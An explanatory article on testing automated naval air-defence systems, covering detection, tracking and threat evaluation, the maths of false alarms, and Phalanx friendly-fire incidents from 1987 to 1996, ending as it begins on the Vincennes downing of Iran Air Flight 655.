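# Testing AI-controlled naval defence systems: safety assurance and the record of false alarms

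## How a warship's automated defence works, and how it can go wrong

Most large warships carry a combat system, which links sensors, computers, displays and weapons so that they work together. In air defence, it must find incoming missiles and aircraft, sort the dangerous ones from the rest, and aim and fire weapons at them in time. The crew can set the system to wait for a person's approval before firing, or to fire unless a person stops it.

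*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) traces automated defences back to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented during the Second World War. It found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences on land or at sea. The operating principle has hardly changed since the 1940s. A radar finds and follows objects, a computer ranks them, and a weapon engages the most urgent. Radars and computers have improved a great deal, and navies have recently begun testing software that learns from data.

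A weapon quick enough to stop a missile can also hit a friendly aircraft before anyone intervenes. Testers therefore have to consider both failures to respond to real attacks and shots at things that were not threats. A change that reduces one of these errors often increases the other. Navies keep much of their test data secret.

### One engagement, step by step

*Chapter 1 Introduction*, a training text for American naval officers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, opens with an imaginary engagement. A cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast at two in the morning. A receiver that detects signals from other radars picks up a transmission, and a computer compares it with a library of radar types. This gives the crew a direction and a probable owner, but no distance. The ship's long-range radar then gets a faint echo on the same bearing, which supplies the distance.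 As the aircraft comes closer, another radar measures its height and allows the crew to plot its course and speed accurately.

Detection is difficult because a radar receiver also picks up energy from rain, the sea surface, jamming and its own circuits, so the software cannot treat every echo as an object. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001), which covers a self-defence system for American aircraft carriers, describes the usual remedy. The computer declares an object only when, for example, four echoes fall in roughly the right places during seven sweeps of the radar.

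The software then opens a track, a running record of that object's position, speed and assigned identity. It must match each later echo to the right track. Because each echo carries some measurement error, the software smooths the sequence with a filter that estimates where the object is and where it will be next. The right amount of smoothing depends on the use. On the carrier system, engineers deliberately made the filter that schedules weapons slow to respond, so that assignments would not keep changing, but made the filter that points the missile's guidance radar much more responsive.

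Identification means labelling the track, for example as friendly, hostile or unknown. According to SIPRI, air defence software does this mostly by course and speed. A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx, for example, checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. Crews also load the routes of civil and friendly aircraft to mark zones where it is safe to fire.

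Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence proves much less because the aircraft may be an enemy, a neutral with no code, or a friend whose equipment has failed. In practice, IFF can confirm only friends, and close-in guns seldom have it. In the training text, the aircraft's behaviour settles the question when its radar stops searching and fixes on a single target, a sign that a missile launch is near. The officer on watch judges this to be hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may use force.

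The system then ranks tracks by danger and chooses a weapon for each, a step called threat evaluation and weapon assignment. The algorithm in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) first pairs each threat with the asset it endangers, then looks for the best weapon for each target. It uses a variant of the stable-marriage method, which matches items on two lists so that no two items would both rank each other above their assigned matches. The algorithm's weights are adjustable. On American ships, people make such adjustments through doctrine, which the navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes as conditions entered in advance that adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. On the carrier system, the decision to engage is based on this doctrine.

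The computer calculates a predicted intercept point, where the missile and target should meet, and in the training text the officer releases the weapon. The ship's sensors track both objects while guidance commands correct the missile's path, and a proximity fuze sets off the warhead once it is close enough. The crew must still check the result. In this example, the radar shows the aircraft falling and its transmissions stop. If it had survived, the ship would have had to fire again. Engineers call this pattern shoot-look-shoot, and each look takes seconds.

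Military writers call the whole sequence a kill chain because an interruption at any stage can break it, as *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains. But if the system labels an object wrongly, the error passes from step to step without stopping the sequence. The system can then rank the object, choose a weapon and aim without further error, and still have the wrong target.

A label can also pass from ship to ship. Tactical data links are radio networks over which combat systems exchange tracks, so that a crew can act on what another ship's radar has found. The American Cooperative Engagement Capability also shares the radar returns themselves. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes how this lets a ship fire at a target that its own radar cannot detect. But sharing also means that one ship's false track may appear on every display in the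 group, and Thomas and colleagues mention the need to limit this.

### Why a computer does the work

The main reason is the shape of the Earth. Radar waves travel nearly straight while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile that flies low stays hidden until it is close. For a radar and a target at given heights in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which one has a line of sight to the other is

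d = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

The constant comes from the formula for the distance to the horizon, which is about √(2Rh) from a height h above a sphere of radius R. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so engineers set R to four-thirds of the Earth's true radius, or about 8,495 km. For a height of one metre (0.001 km), the distance is √(2 × 8,495 × 0.001), or 4.12 km.

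A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km away at best. The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 32 seconds at 850 m/s. A taller mast helps only a little, because detection distance grows with the square root of height. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m adds less than 8 km, or about 25 seconds against the slower missile. Humid air just above the sea can also disturb the radar beam and leave gaps several kilometres from where the crew would expect them, so the real warning time may be shorter.

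The steps described above have to fit into this time. If the radar sweeps the horizon once every five seconds, seven sweeps take 30 seconds from first to last, which is almost the whole warning against the faster missile. To save time, the carrier system can open a track on a single echo if the radar measures a high closing speed and the object would soon reach the ship, and on two or three echoes in other cases. Any time saved can be used for another shot. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) likewise states that earlier detection and faster decisions give fleets more opportunities to engage.

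Missiles that arrive from high altitude appear above the horizon sooner, but they are also faster. In a CBS television report of February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper described Houthi ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound and said a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The captain of USS Mason said the ship could detect them one to two minutes out, so most of the warning time is spent on things other than the captain's decision.

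Ships arrange their weapons in layers so that if one layer misses a missile, another can still stop it. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials said in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. It is not public why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, and the official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to comment.

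### Who decides to fire

Military documents classify weapons by what a person does at the moment of firing. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each engagement. With a "human on the loop", the system fires by itself within set limits and a person can stop it; on a ship this is the supervised automatic mode. With a "human out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses much the same categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive bases them on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is.

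SIPRI found that navies and armies intend all their air defence systems to work under human supervision. It assumed that close-in guns normally run in the supervised automatic mode, since they are the last line of defence. It reported that the Aegis combat system on larger American ships runs fully automatically only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. It warned that there was too little information on the actual rules to compare them in detail.

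In supervised mode, an operator can stop Phalanx from firing but has only seconds to do so. The naval history blog Naval Gazing gives typical ranges of 6,000 yards for detection and 2,000 yards for opening fire. A missile covers the 4,000 yards between them in about 12 seconds at 300 m/s and about 4 seconds at 850 m/s. An alert operator who already doubts the track might stop the gun in 12 seconds. Four seconds is hardly enough to read a display, so at that speed supervised mode differs little from having no person involved in the shot.

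This is why a commentary in War on the Rocks argues that phrases like "human in the loop" falsely imply continuous oversight, when the judgment that counts comes before anyone uses the weapon. The objection is largely right for ships, where a captain makes most of the decision by switching on the automatic mode, setting the speed limits and marking out the safe zones. But the veto still matters against slower targets, which include most of the aircraft a ship might hit by mistake.

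### What "AI-controlled" means

Nearly everything described so far is rule-based automation, in which software follows conditions written by engineers and set by the crew. For example, the system engages an object if it is closing, its path ends at the ship and its speed is within the limits. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody wrote down the conditions under which it classifies a track as hostile.

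When people call a ship's defences "AI-controlled", they usually mean rule-based systems. Learned components have appeared mainly in trials. Official language does not make this distinction clear. In May 2021 the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* announced trials of two programs on Royal Navy ships: Startle, which gives alerts and recommendations to sailors monitoring the air picture, and Sycoiea, which evaluates threats and assigns weapons. The announcement calls both AI without stating whether either learned anything from data, and ships already used written rules to evaluate threats. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

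The difference between rule-based and learned systems matters most after something goes wrong. Investigators of a rule-based system can find the condition that led it to fire, and engineers can change that condition. A learned component may have no such condition to find, and retraining it to fix one error can introduce others. Rule-based systems can still be unsafe, because the rules can be badly chosen or the crew can misread the result even when the rules work as intended.

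### Four kinds of error

A false alarm is a report of a threat where there is none, whether or not anyone fires. In a misidentification, the system or its crew mistakes a real object for something else, such as a friendly aircraft for a missile. A wrong engagement is firing at something the ship should not have fired at. A missed threat is a real attack that the system or its crew fails to detect, recognise or engage.

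These errors overlap. Labelling an airliner hostile is a misidentification that also raises a false alarm, and it becomes a wrong engagement only if the crew or the system fires. Labelling a hostile missile friendly is also a misidentification, but it leads to a missed threat.

The terms apply whether a person or a machine made the mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, although, according to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted in a Human Rights Watch review (2023), includes among the possible causes of failure human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, software errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

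### Thresholds and rare threats

Each yes-or-no decision the software makes depends on a threshold someone has chosen, and a more sensitive threshold misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. The rule for opening a track shows how large the increase in false alarms can be. Suppose that a real missile returns a usable echo on 60% of sweeps, that random clutter produces one in the right place on 1% of sweeps, and that sweeps are independent. If the software requires four echoes in seven sweeps, it misses the missile 29% of the time. Requiring only three reduces that to 10%, but the chance that clutter alone passes the test rises about a hundredfold, from 3.4 to 340 in ten million.

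Better radar measurements can ease the trade-off between opening tracks quickly and avoiding false ones. Thomas and colleagues used radars that measure closing speed accurately, and their software compares the speeds from successive echoes. Random clutter seldom produces two matching speeds. With one of the radars, this comparison cut the rate of false tracks by several orders of magnitude, even though the system needed fewer echoes to open a track.

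Even so, the tracking software could not meet the requirement by itself. If the system is to fire automatically, Thomas and colleagues write, the average time between false engagements has to be "many, many years". Their system therefore gives each new track a score, the logarithm (base 10) of the average number of hours between false tracks in similar conditions. A score of 4 means one false track in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. If the score is too low for automatic fire, the system waits for more echoes and raises the score according to how likely each echo is to belong there by chance. That probability is

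P = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

where A is the size of the window in which the software expects the next echo, G the size of the whole self-defence region, and N the number of echoes in that region per sweep. If the window takes up a thousandth of the region, 50 stray echoes give a 5% chance of a false match, and 500 give 39%. In heavy clutter each echo proves less, so the system must either wait longer or accept more risk.

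A different difficulty arises because real attacks are rare. Take 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and a classifier that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. It flags 9.9 of the hostile tracks, on average, and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) = 9%

If about one track in a thousand is hostile, a classifier that most people would call 99% accurate is wrong in ten alerts out of eleven. If half the tracks were hostile, it would be right in 99% of its alerts. To make even half the alerts real when one track in a thousand is hostile, designers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

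A second check helps if it draws on different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and were applied only to the flagged tracks, it would leave about 10 real alerts and 1 false one. This assumes the two checks fail independently, but two programs fed by the same radar often fail together.

### Two kinds of testing

Engineers use developmental testing to find and fix faults while they are still designing a system. In operational testing, service crews run the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in use. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, here called the Pentagon's operational test office, approves the plans for operational tests and reports to Congress. A system can do well in developmental testing but badly in operational testing, because tired sailors, crowded airspace and an enemy who uses decoys are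 hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Both kinds are better suited to finding missed threats than to measuring rare false engagements. In a typical firing exercise the crew expects an attack and most of the objects of interest are targets, so the mix of tracks is very different from that in the example above. The required error rate is also too low to observe directly. If wrong engagements occur at random, a navy would have to watch about thirty ship-years of automatic operation without seeing one to show, with 95% confidence, that its ships in automatic mode would make no more than one in ten years of operation. No test programme at sea lasts that long, so the rest of the evidence has to come from simulation, radar recordings made on ordinary patrols, and engineering argument.

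## The Phalanx gun: tests and wrong engagements, 1973–1996

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Navies had prepared to shoot down aircraft, and few ships had any defence against a small missile flying just above the sea. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the US Navy responded by developing short-range missiles and asking General Dynamics for a gun that could find, track and shoot at a missile automatically. General Dynamics developed Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels. Production models first went to sea in 1980, and Phalanx has since become the most common weapon of its kind. In its first decades in service, one Phalanx did not fire during a real attack, and three others hit friendly ships or aircraft.

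### How the gun works

A single Phalanx mounting does the jobs that a larger combat system divides among several radars, computers and weapons. The upper of its two radars turns 90 times a minute and detects objects out to about 10 nautical miles. The computer starts tracking each object and applies the three tests described earlier, which concern the object's approach, path and speed. It can handle up to six threats at a time, in order of priority.

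None of these tests identifies the object. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft that flies low towards the ship at a suitable speed can pass all three. Operators can raise the minimum speed to exclude more aircraft, but this also excludes more slow missiles. The measured speed can also be wrong. According to Naval Gazing, the first model's radar sometimes picked up a helicopter's spinning blades and greatly overestimated how fast the helicopter was approaching. Engineers corrected this in the next version, Block 1, which entered service in 1988.

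The lower radar locks on to the chosen target and aims the gun. NavWeaps says the gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles, twice the 2,000 yards (1,830 m) given by Naval Gazing. The shorter distance fits the ammunition better, since NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of 1,490 m and a muzzle velocity of 1,113 m/s. If the gun opens fire at 1,830 m on a missile approaching at 300 m/s, the first bullet meets the missile about 1.3 seconds later, some 1,440 m from the ship.

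At the original rate of 50 rounds a second, about 65 bullets leave the gun in that time. The lower radar tracks both the bullets and the target. The computer works out how close the bullets will pass and shifts the barrels to bring that distance to zero. This technique, called closed-loop spotting, corrects small alignment errors that the gun would otherwise repeat with every round. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that closed-loop spotting makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

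The gun stops firing at a target when it disappears from the radar, or when it changes speed and direction abruptly as it breaks up. The bullets are solid metal darts without explosive, and those that miss can travel about 5,500 m, more than three times their effective range. Software and mechanical stops prevent the gun from firing into its own ship, but they do not protect nearby ships. When the US Army adapted Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq in 2005, it used explosive bullets that destroy themselves in flight, so that they would not land on friendly people.

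The crew chooses the gun's mode. In standby, it cannot engage anything. In manual mode, the system tracks and aims, and a person orders it to fire. In automatic mode, it can fire without an order, under supervision.

### What the navy tested

The navy installed a prototype on USS King in 1973 for evaluation. In 1975 it put another on the hulk of the destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship, including a Walleye television-guided glide bomb. The gun destroyed every one before it reached the ship, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Operational tests followed in 1977 on the destroyer USS Bigelow, where the gun picked out small, missile-like targets against a background of nearby islands, despite heavy jamming. It also exceeded the navy's requirements for reliability and maintenance.

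The perfect score from the Cunningham trials is hard to interpret because NavWeaps does not give the number of missiles fired. A gun that stops only 74% of missiles would have one chance in twenty of stopping ten out of ten, and a gun that stops 55% would have the same chance of stopping five out of five.

The larger gap is in testing for wrong engagements. Bigelow's trials near islands did test whether the gun could ignore something harmless. But the published descriptions mention no friendly aircraft flying towards the ship, no decoys from a neighbouring vessel, no wreckage falling after a hit and no other ship in the line of fire. The Cunningham was a hulk, so its firings also could not show whether a crew would put the gun in the right mode on a quiet evening.

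After Argentine Exocet missiles hit British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the American navy wanted to test Phalanx against similar attacks. It mounted the gun on another old destroyer, the Stoddard, and fired many kinds of target at it for a year from November 1983, some with live warheads. A second series of trials ran from June 1985 to early 1990 and led to improvements against targets that dive or turn sharply. Like the earlier trials, both series mostly added evidence about whether the gun missed threats. During the second series, a ship with a Phalanx faced a real Exocet attack.

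### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of the report, which describes the attack almost minute by minute. The report identifies the aircraft as a Mirage fighter, although Naval Gazing describes it as a converted business jet.

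Stark's crew had the aircraft on radar from 20:58. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's command centre, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody noticed. The aircraft fired the first missile at 21:07. In the same minute the tactical action officer saw the turn on radar, tried to have the captain called and ordered the warnings sent. The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later, and Stark fired none of its weapons.

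The Phalanx was in standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge. Three days after the attack, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. But the inquiry found that nobody had even put the gun into manual mode.

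Brindel also said the crew normally kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That fear was reasonable given how Phalanx selects targets, but it contributed to a missed threat. His claim that there was no time is weaker. By Naval Gazing's figures, Phalanx usually detects a target at 6,000 yards, a distance an Exocet flying at 600 miles an hour covers in about 20 seconds. The officer in charge had seen the aircraft turn towards the ship about two minutes before the impact.

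False alarms had weakened another of the ship's defences. Stark carried a receiver that should have detected the radar in an approaching Exocet. Its operator said he had turned off the audible missile warning because it went off too easily and distracted him, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*. In the minutes before the attack, the watch was also reporting a surface vessel that seemed likely to pass within 1,000 yards. A later check with a second radar showed nothing there.

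The Phalanx might not have stopped the missiles even if someone had switched it on. It had intermittently failed one of its routine operability tests, and engineers later traced the fault to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. The captain knew of the problem when the ship sailed that morning. He did not report it to his superiors because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would still work in an override mode, and a replacement for the suspected part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March and had missed a required calibration firing. Some wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area. The missiles also approached from about 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot.

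The gun gave no alarm, but this is poor evidence of a fault. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* thought it suspicious because the gun should give an alarm even in manual mode, but it was not in manual mode. Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Sharp's inquiry put most of the blame on Brindel's leadership and a poorly prepared watch team. It concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

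On 14 May, three days before the attack on Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the aircraft to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The aircraft never turned towards the ship. On the same day, the navy ran simulated Exocet attacks off Puerto Rico against a cruiser and a frigate of Stark's class. The Naval Institute's article reports that the defences rated only "adequate" and that the ships' sensors sometimes lost track of the missile. A prepared crew would therefore have had a much better chance than Stark's, but could still have failed.

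### USS El Paso, 1989

On 11 October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx in a routine exercise with the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, about 80 miles off the coast of Virginia. Rounds from the gun struck Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring another sailor. The navy's first statement mentioned only "unidentified objects" from the gun. The usual explanation is that the Phalanx had already hit its target drone and fired at it again as the drone fell towards the sea.

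That explanation fits the way the gun works. A damaged drone that keeps coming towards the ship fast enough can still pass all three tests, and it may not swerve sharply enough for the computer to count it as destroyed. The gun follows the drone as it falls, which lowers the barrels towards the horizon, where other ships are. People chose the firing area and the positions of the two ships. The public accounts do not make clear whether the second burst was automatic or someone ordered it, so the accident cannot safely be attributed to automatic firing.

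Block 1, then entering service, included new rules for ceasing fire earlier. According to NavWeaps, these were meant to save ammunition and let the gun engage more targets. Shorter bursts also put fewer stray bullets in the air, but they do not help the computer detect a ship beyond the target.

### USS Jarrett, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri as it shelled the Iraqi-held coast. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst that hit the battleship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, this happened during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that draws a missile's radar away from the ship, and Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned" and fired at the chaff.

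The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate events. The Silkworm attack came at about five in the morning. That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well ashore. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, which drifted between the two American ships, and Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to it and fired. Naval Gazing also separates the events. It notes that most accounts merge them, but that the most detailed one, by the naval historian Paul Stilwell, does not. The version with two events is more convincing because it accounts for the change of escort and the source of the alarm.

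It also means there was no missile when Jarrett's gun fired. People raised the false alarm and launched the chaff, and Jarrett's crew had already set the gun to automatic. The system then misidentified the chaff and fired without an order. Of the four incidents, this is the clearest case of a wrong engagement by the machine itself.

Calling it a malfunction explains little about why the gun engaged the chaff. Chaff drifts at roughly the speed of the wind, so a suitable minimum speed should have excluded it as a target. The crew may have set the limit too low, or the radar may have measured the wrong speed, and the Department of Defense does not specify which. If the gun was working as designed, the fault lay in the design or the settings, and other ships could have had it too.

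The damage was slight because Missouri was two to three miles away, close to the bullets' maximum range. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit. Most bounced off, and one went through a guest cabin. The Department of Defense reports no casualties, but Naval Gazing mentions one slight injury.

### Yūgiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other man had grazes.

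The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that the shootdown was first blamed on a mechanical failure and later on human error. According to NavWeaps, the review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer ordered it to fire before the A-6 had flown out of range. NavWeaps and Naval Gazing add that the radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target.

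These accounts do not conflict. The radar selected the wrong object, and a person then gave the order that led the gun to engage it. Unless the board's full findings show otherwise, Yūgiri should not be cited as a case of an automatic gun attacking an aircraft on its own.

The board's criticism of an early order to fire makes sense only if the tow cable was long, and officials disagreed about its length. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official put it at 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 m/s, the longer cable would have brought the target past the ship roughly 25 seconds after the aircraft, so the crew could have let the A-6 fly out of range before firing. A 100-metre cable would have left a gap of about half a second and no safe moment to fire.

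The gun's own tests could not have prevented the mistake, because the aircraft and the target were flying at the same speed on the same course. Any speed limit that accepted one would have accepted the other. The danger was already known. The NavWeaps history recounts a 1967 exercise in which the radar on the destroyer USS Halsey Powell followed a tow cable towards the aircraft pulling it, as the navy had warned operators it could. A shell cut the cable about halfway along. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let an operator see what the gun is pointing at.

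### The four incidents compared

| Ship | Mode | Object engaged | Main cause | Harm | Could an earlier test have revealed the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Standby | None | Crew did not switch the gun to a firing mode | 37 killed by the missiles | A surprise drill could have exposed the unready watch; a routine check had already shown the wiring fault |
| El Paso, 1989 | Unclear | Target drone, probably falling after a hit | Another ship lay in the line of fire | 1 killed, 1 injured | Yes, by tracking a falling drone and recording where the barrels pointed |
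| Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Chaff | System treated a decoy as a threat | About 4 hits on Missouri; at most 1 slight injury | Probably, by launching chaff near an unloaded gun in automatic mode |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Manual, as reported | A-6 towing a target | Radar locked on to the aircraft and an officer ordered fire too early | Aircraft lost, 2 injured | Yes, by rehearsing the pass with the gun unloaded |

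The tests in the last column need no missiles and, apart from the surprise drill, hardly any crew. Each test presents the gun with something it should not shoot and records whether it would have fired. The published accounts of the 1973–1990 trials focus on whether Phalanx could hit its targets.

### Successful use, and the missing error rate

Phalanx's first known success against a hostile missile came on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely intercepted a Houthi missile. American ships and aircraft had already destroyed at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles in the region since October 2023, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, but Gravely's interception was the first reported use of the gun in that campaign. One interception shows that the gun can work in combat, but not how often it would succeed.

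The gun has also held its fire correctly. On the morning of the 1991 Silkworm attack, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes to automatic. Naval Gazing reports that one of them was tracking the missile and that later analysis showed it would have fired if the missile had become a threat to the ship. The gun's tests correctly excluded the passing missile, but that afternoon the same tests in a Phalanx on another ship failed to exclude a cloud of chaff.

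The error rate that matters is the number of wrong engagements per hour in automatic mode, but navies do not publish those hours. Dividing the accidents by the roughly 900 guns built by 2007 would be misleading, because most of those guns spend most of their time in standby or switched off, when they cannot fire at anything. Jarrett's burst is the only one of the four incidents that the sources clearly place in automatic mode. If all the world's Phalanxes had spent a total of 1,000 hours in that mode, one such event would mean a wrong engagement about every six weeks of continuous automatic operation, while a total of a million hours would mean one about every 114 years.

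Even if the hours were known, the rate of wrong engagements would still be uncertain. If wrong engagements happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the rate based on a single event runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate. The count may also be too low, because nobody outside the navy has a reason to report a burst that lands in empty sea.

The hours are not a fair sample either, because captains like Brindel avoid automatic mode when friendly aircraft are flying low nearby, which is when the gun is most likely to make a mistake. A low rate of mistakes would therefore reflect the captains' caution as well as the gun's accuracy, and it could rise sharply if crews began to leave the gun in automatic. To estimate the risk properly, a navy would need to record how many harmless objects passed the three tests while the gun was in automatic, how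 often it fired at them and how often an operator stopped it.

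## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced combat system, and the crew made the mistake even though the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner's height, speed and civilian code.

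### Rules written in advance

Aegis defends a much larger area than Phalanx, which is one gun that applies three tests, and it depends more on rules the crew supplies. Its SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically from flat panels on the ship's superstructure, so it can follow several hundred objects without waiting for an antenna to turn. One set of computers tracks these objects and helps the crew identify them, and another controls the missiles.

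The crew enters its rules as doctrine statements, each of which pairs conditions with an action. The conditions can concern a track's identity, position, height, speed and course. The action may be to label the track, alert an operator or engage. In a simplified example, the system would engage any track that has no friendly identity, flies below 500 feet, exceeds 500 knots and is heading for the ship. Officers prepare a set of statements and switch on those that suit the place and the threat, because a rule that is sensible in mid-ocean could cause the system to engage an airliner if the ship is beneath an airway.

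A separate setting controls how much of an engagement the computer carries out. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation but still need a person to fire. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires automatically under human supervision, and the active doctrine determines its targets. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives partly different names, including a "casualty" mode for a ship about to be hit, so published descriptions should be read with some caution.

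People fired the missiles on 3 July, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The captain turned a firing key, and an operator confirmed the order aloud, then pressed a button marked "firing authorize". One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in place. The navy left the section on Aegis doctrine blank in the released report, so outsiders cannot check which doctrine statements were active.

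### The first tests

Before the launch of USS Ticonderoga, the first Aegis cruiser, navy officials were confident in the system. They based this confidence on trials in which it tracked real objects and on tests with simulators, according to GAO's *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program*. GAO, the General Accounting Office, audited federal programmes for Congress.

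The navy commissioned Ticonderoga in January 1983, but operational testing of Aegis was due to run from May to September. GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) concluded that the ship had entered service without adequate testing of its combat system. It also asked the Secretary of Defense to closely monitor a navy proposal to modify an existing target so that it could test Aegis fully. The navy evidently did not yet have a target that could do so.

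Congress set up the Pentagon's operational test office in the same year, partly in response to complaints of this kind. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published on 26 July 1988, two days before Fogarty signed his report, covered six weapon systems, including Aegis. Time reported that the auditors still faulted the test agencies' stated findings on all six. Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, presented the results to a congressional panel that September, but she kept to generalities because the details were classified. The criticism shows that official test conclusions about Aegis deserved less trust than they had received, but it does not show that the system performed badly.

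### The fight with the gunboats

By the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq had been attacking shipping in the Gulf for four years. After the attack on USS Stark in 1987, American captains received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

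At about 09:45 Iranian time on 3 July, small Iranian boats fired towards a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13. The fighting was still under way when the airliner took off.

Blame for the fight is disputed. Fogarty and his superiors held that the Iranians started it. Iran argued in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, that the American ships had provoked the fight by entering Iranian waters. Vincennes told the airliner by radio that the cruiser was in international waters, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged in a 1992 television interview that it had been in Iranian waters.

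### Seven minutes

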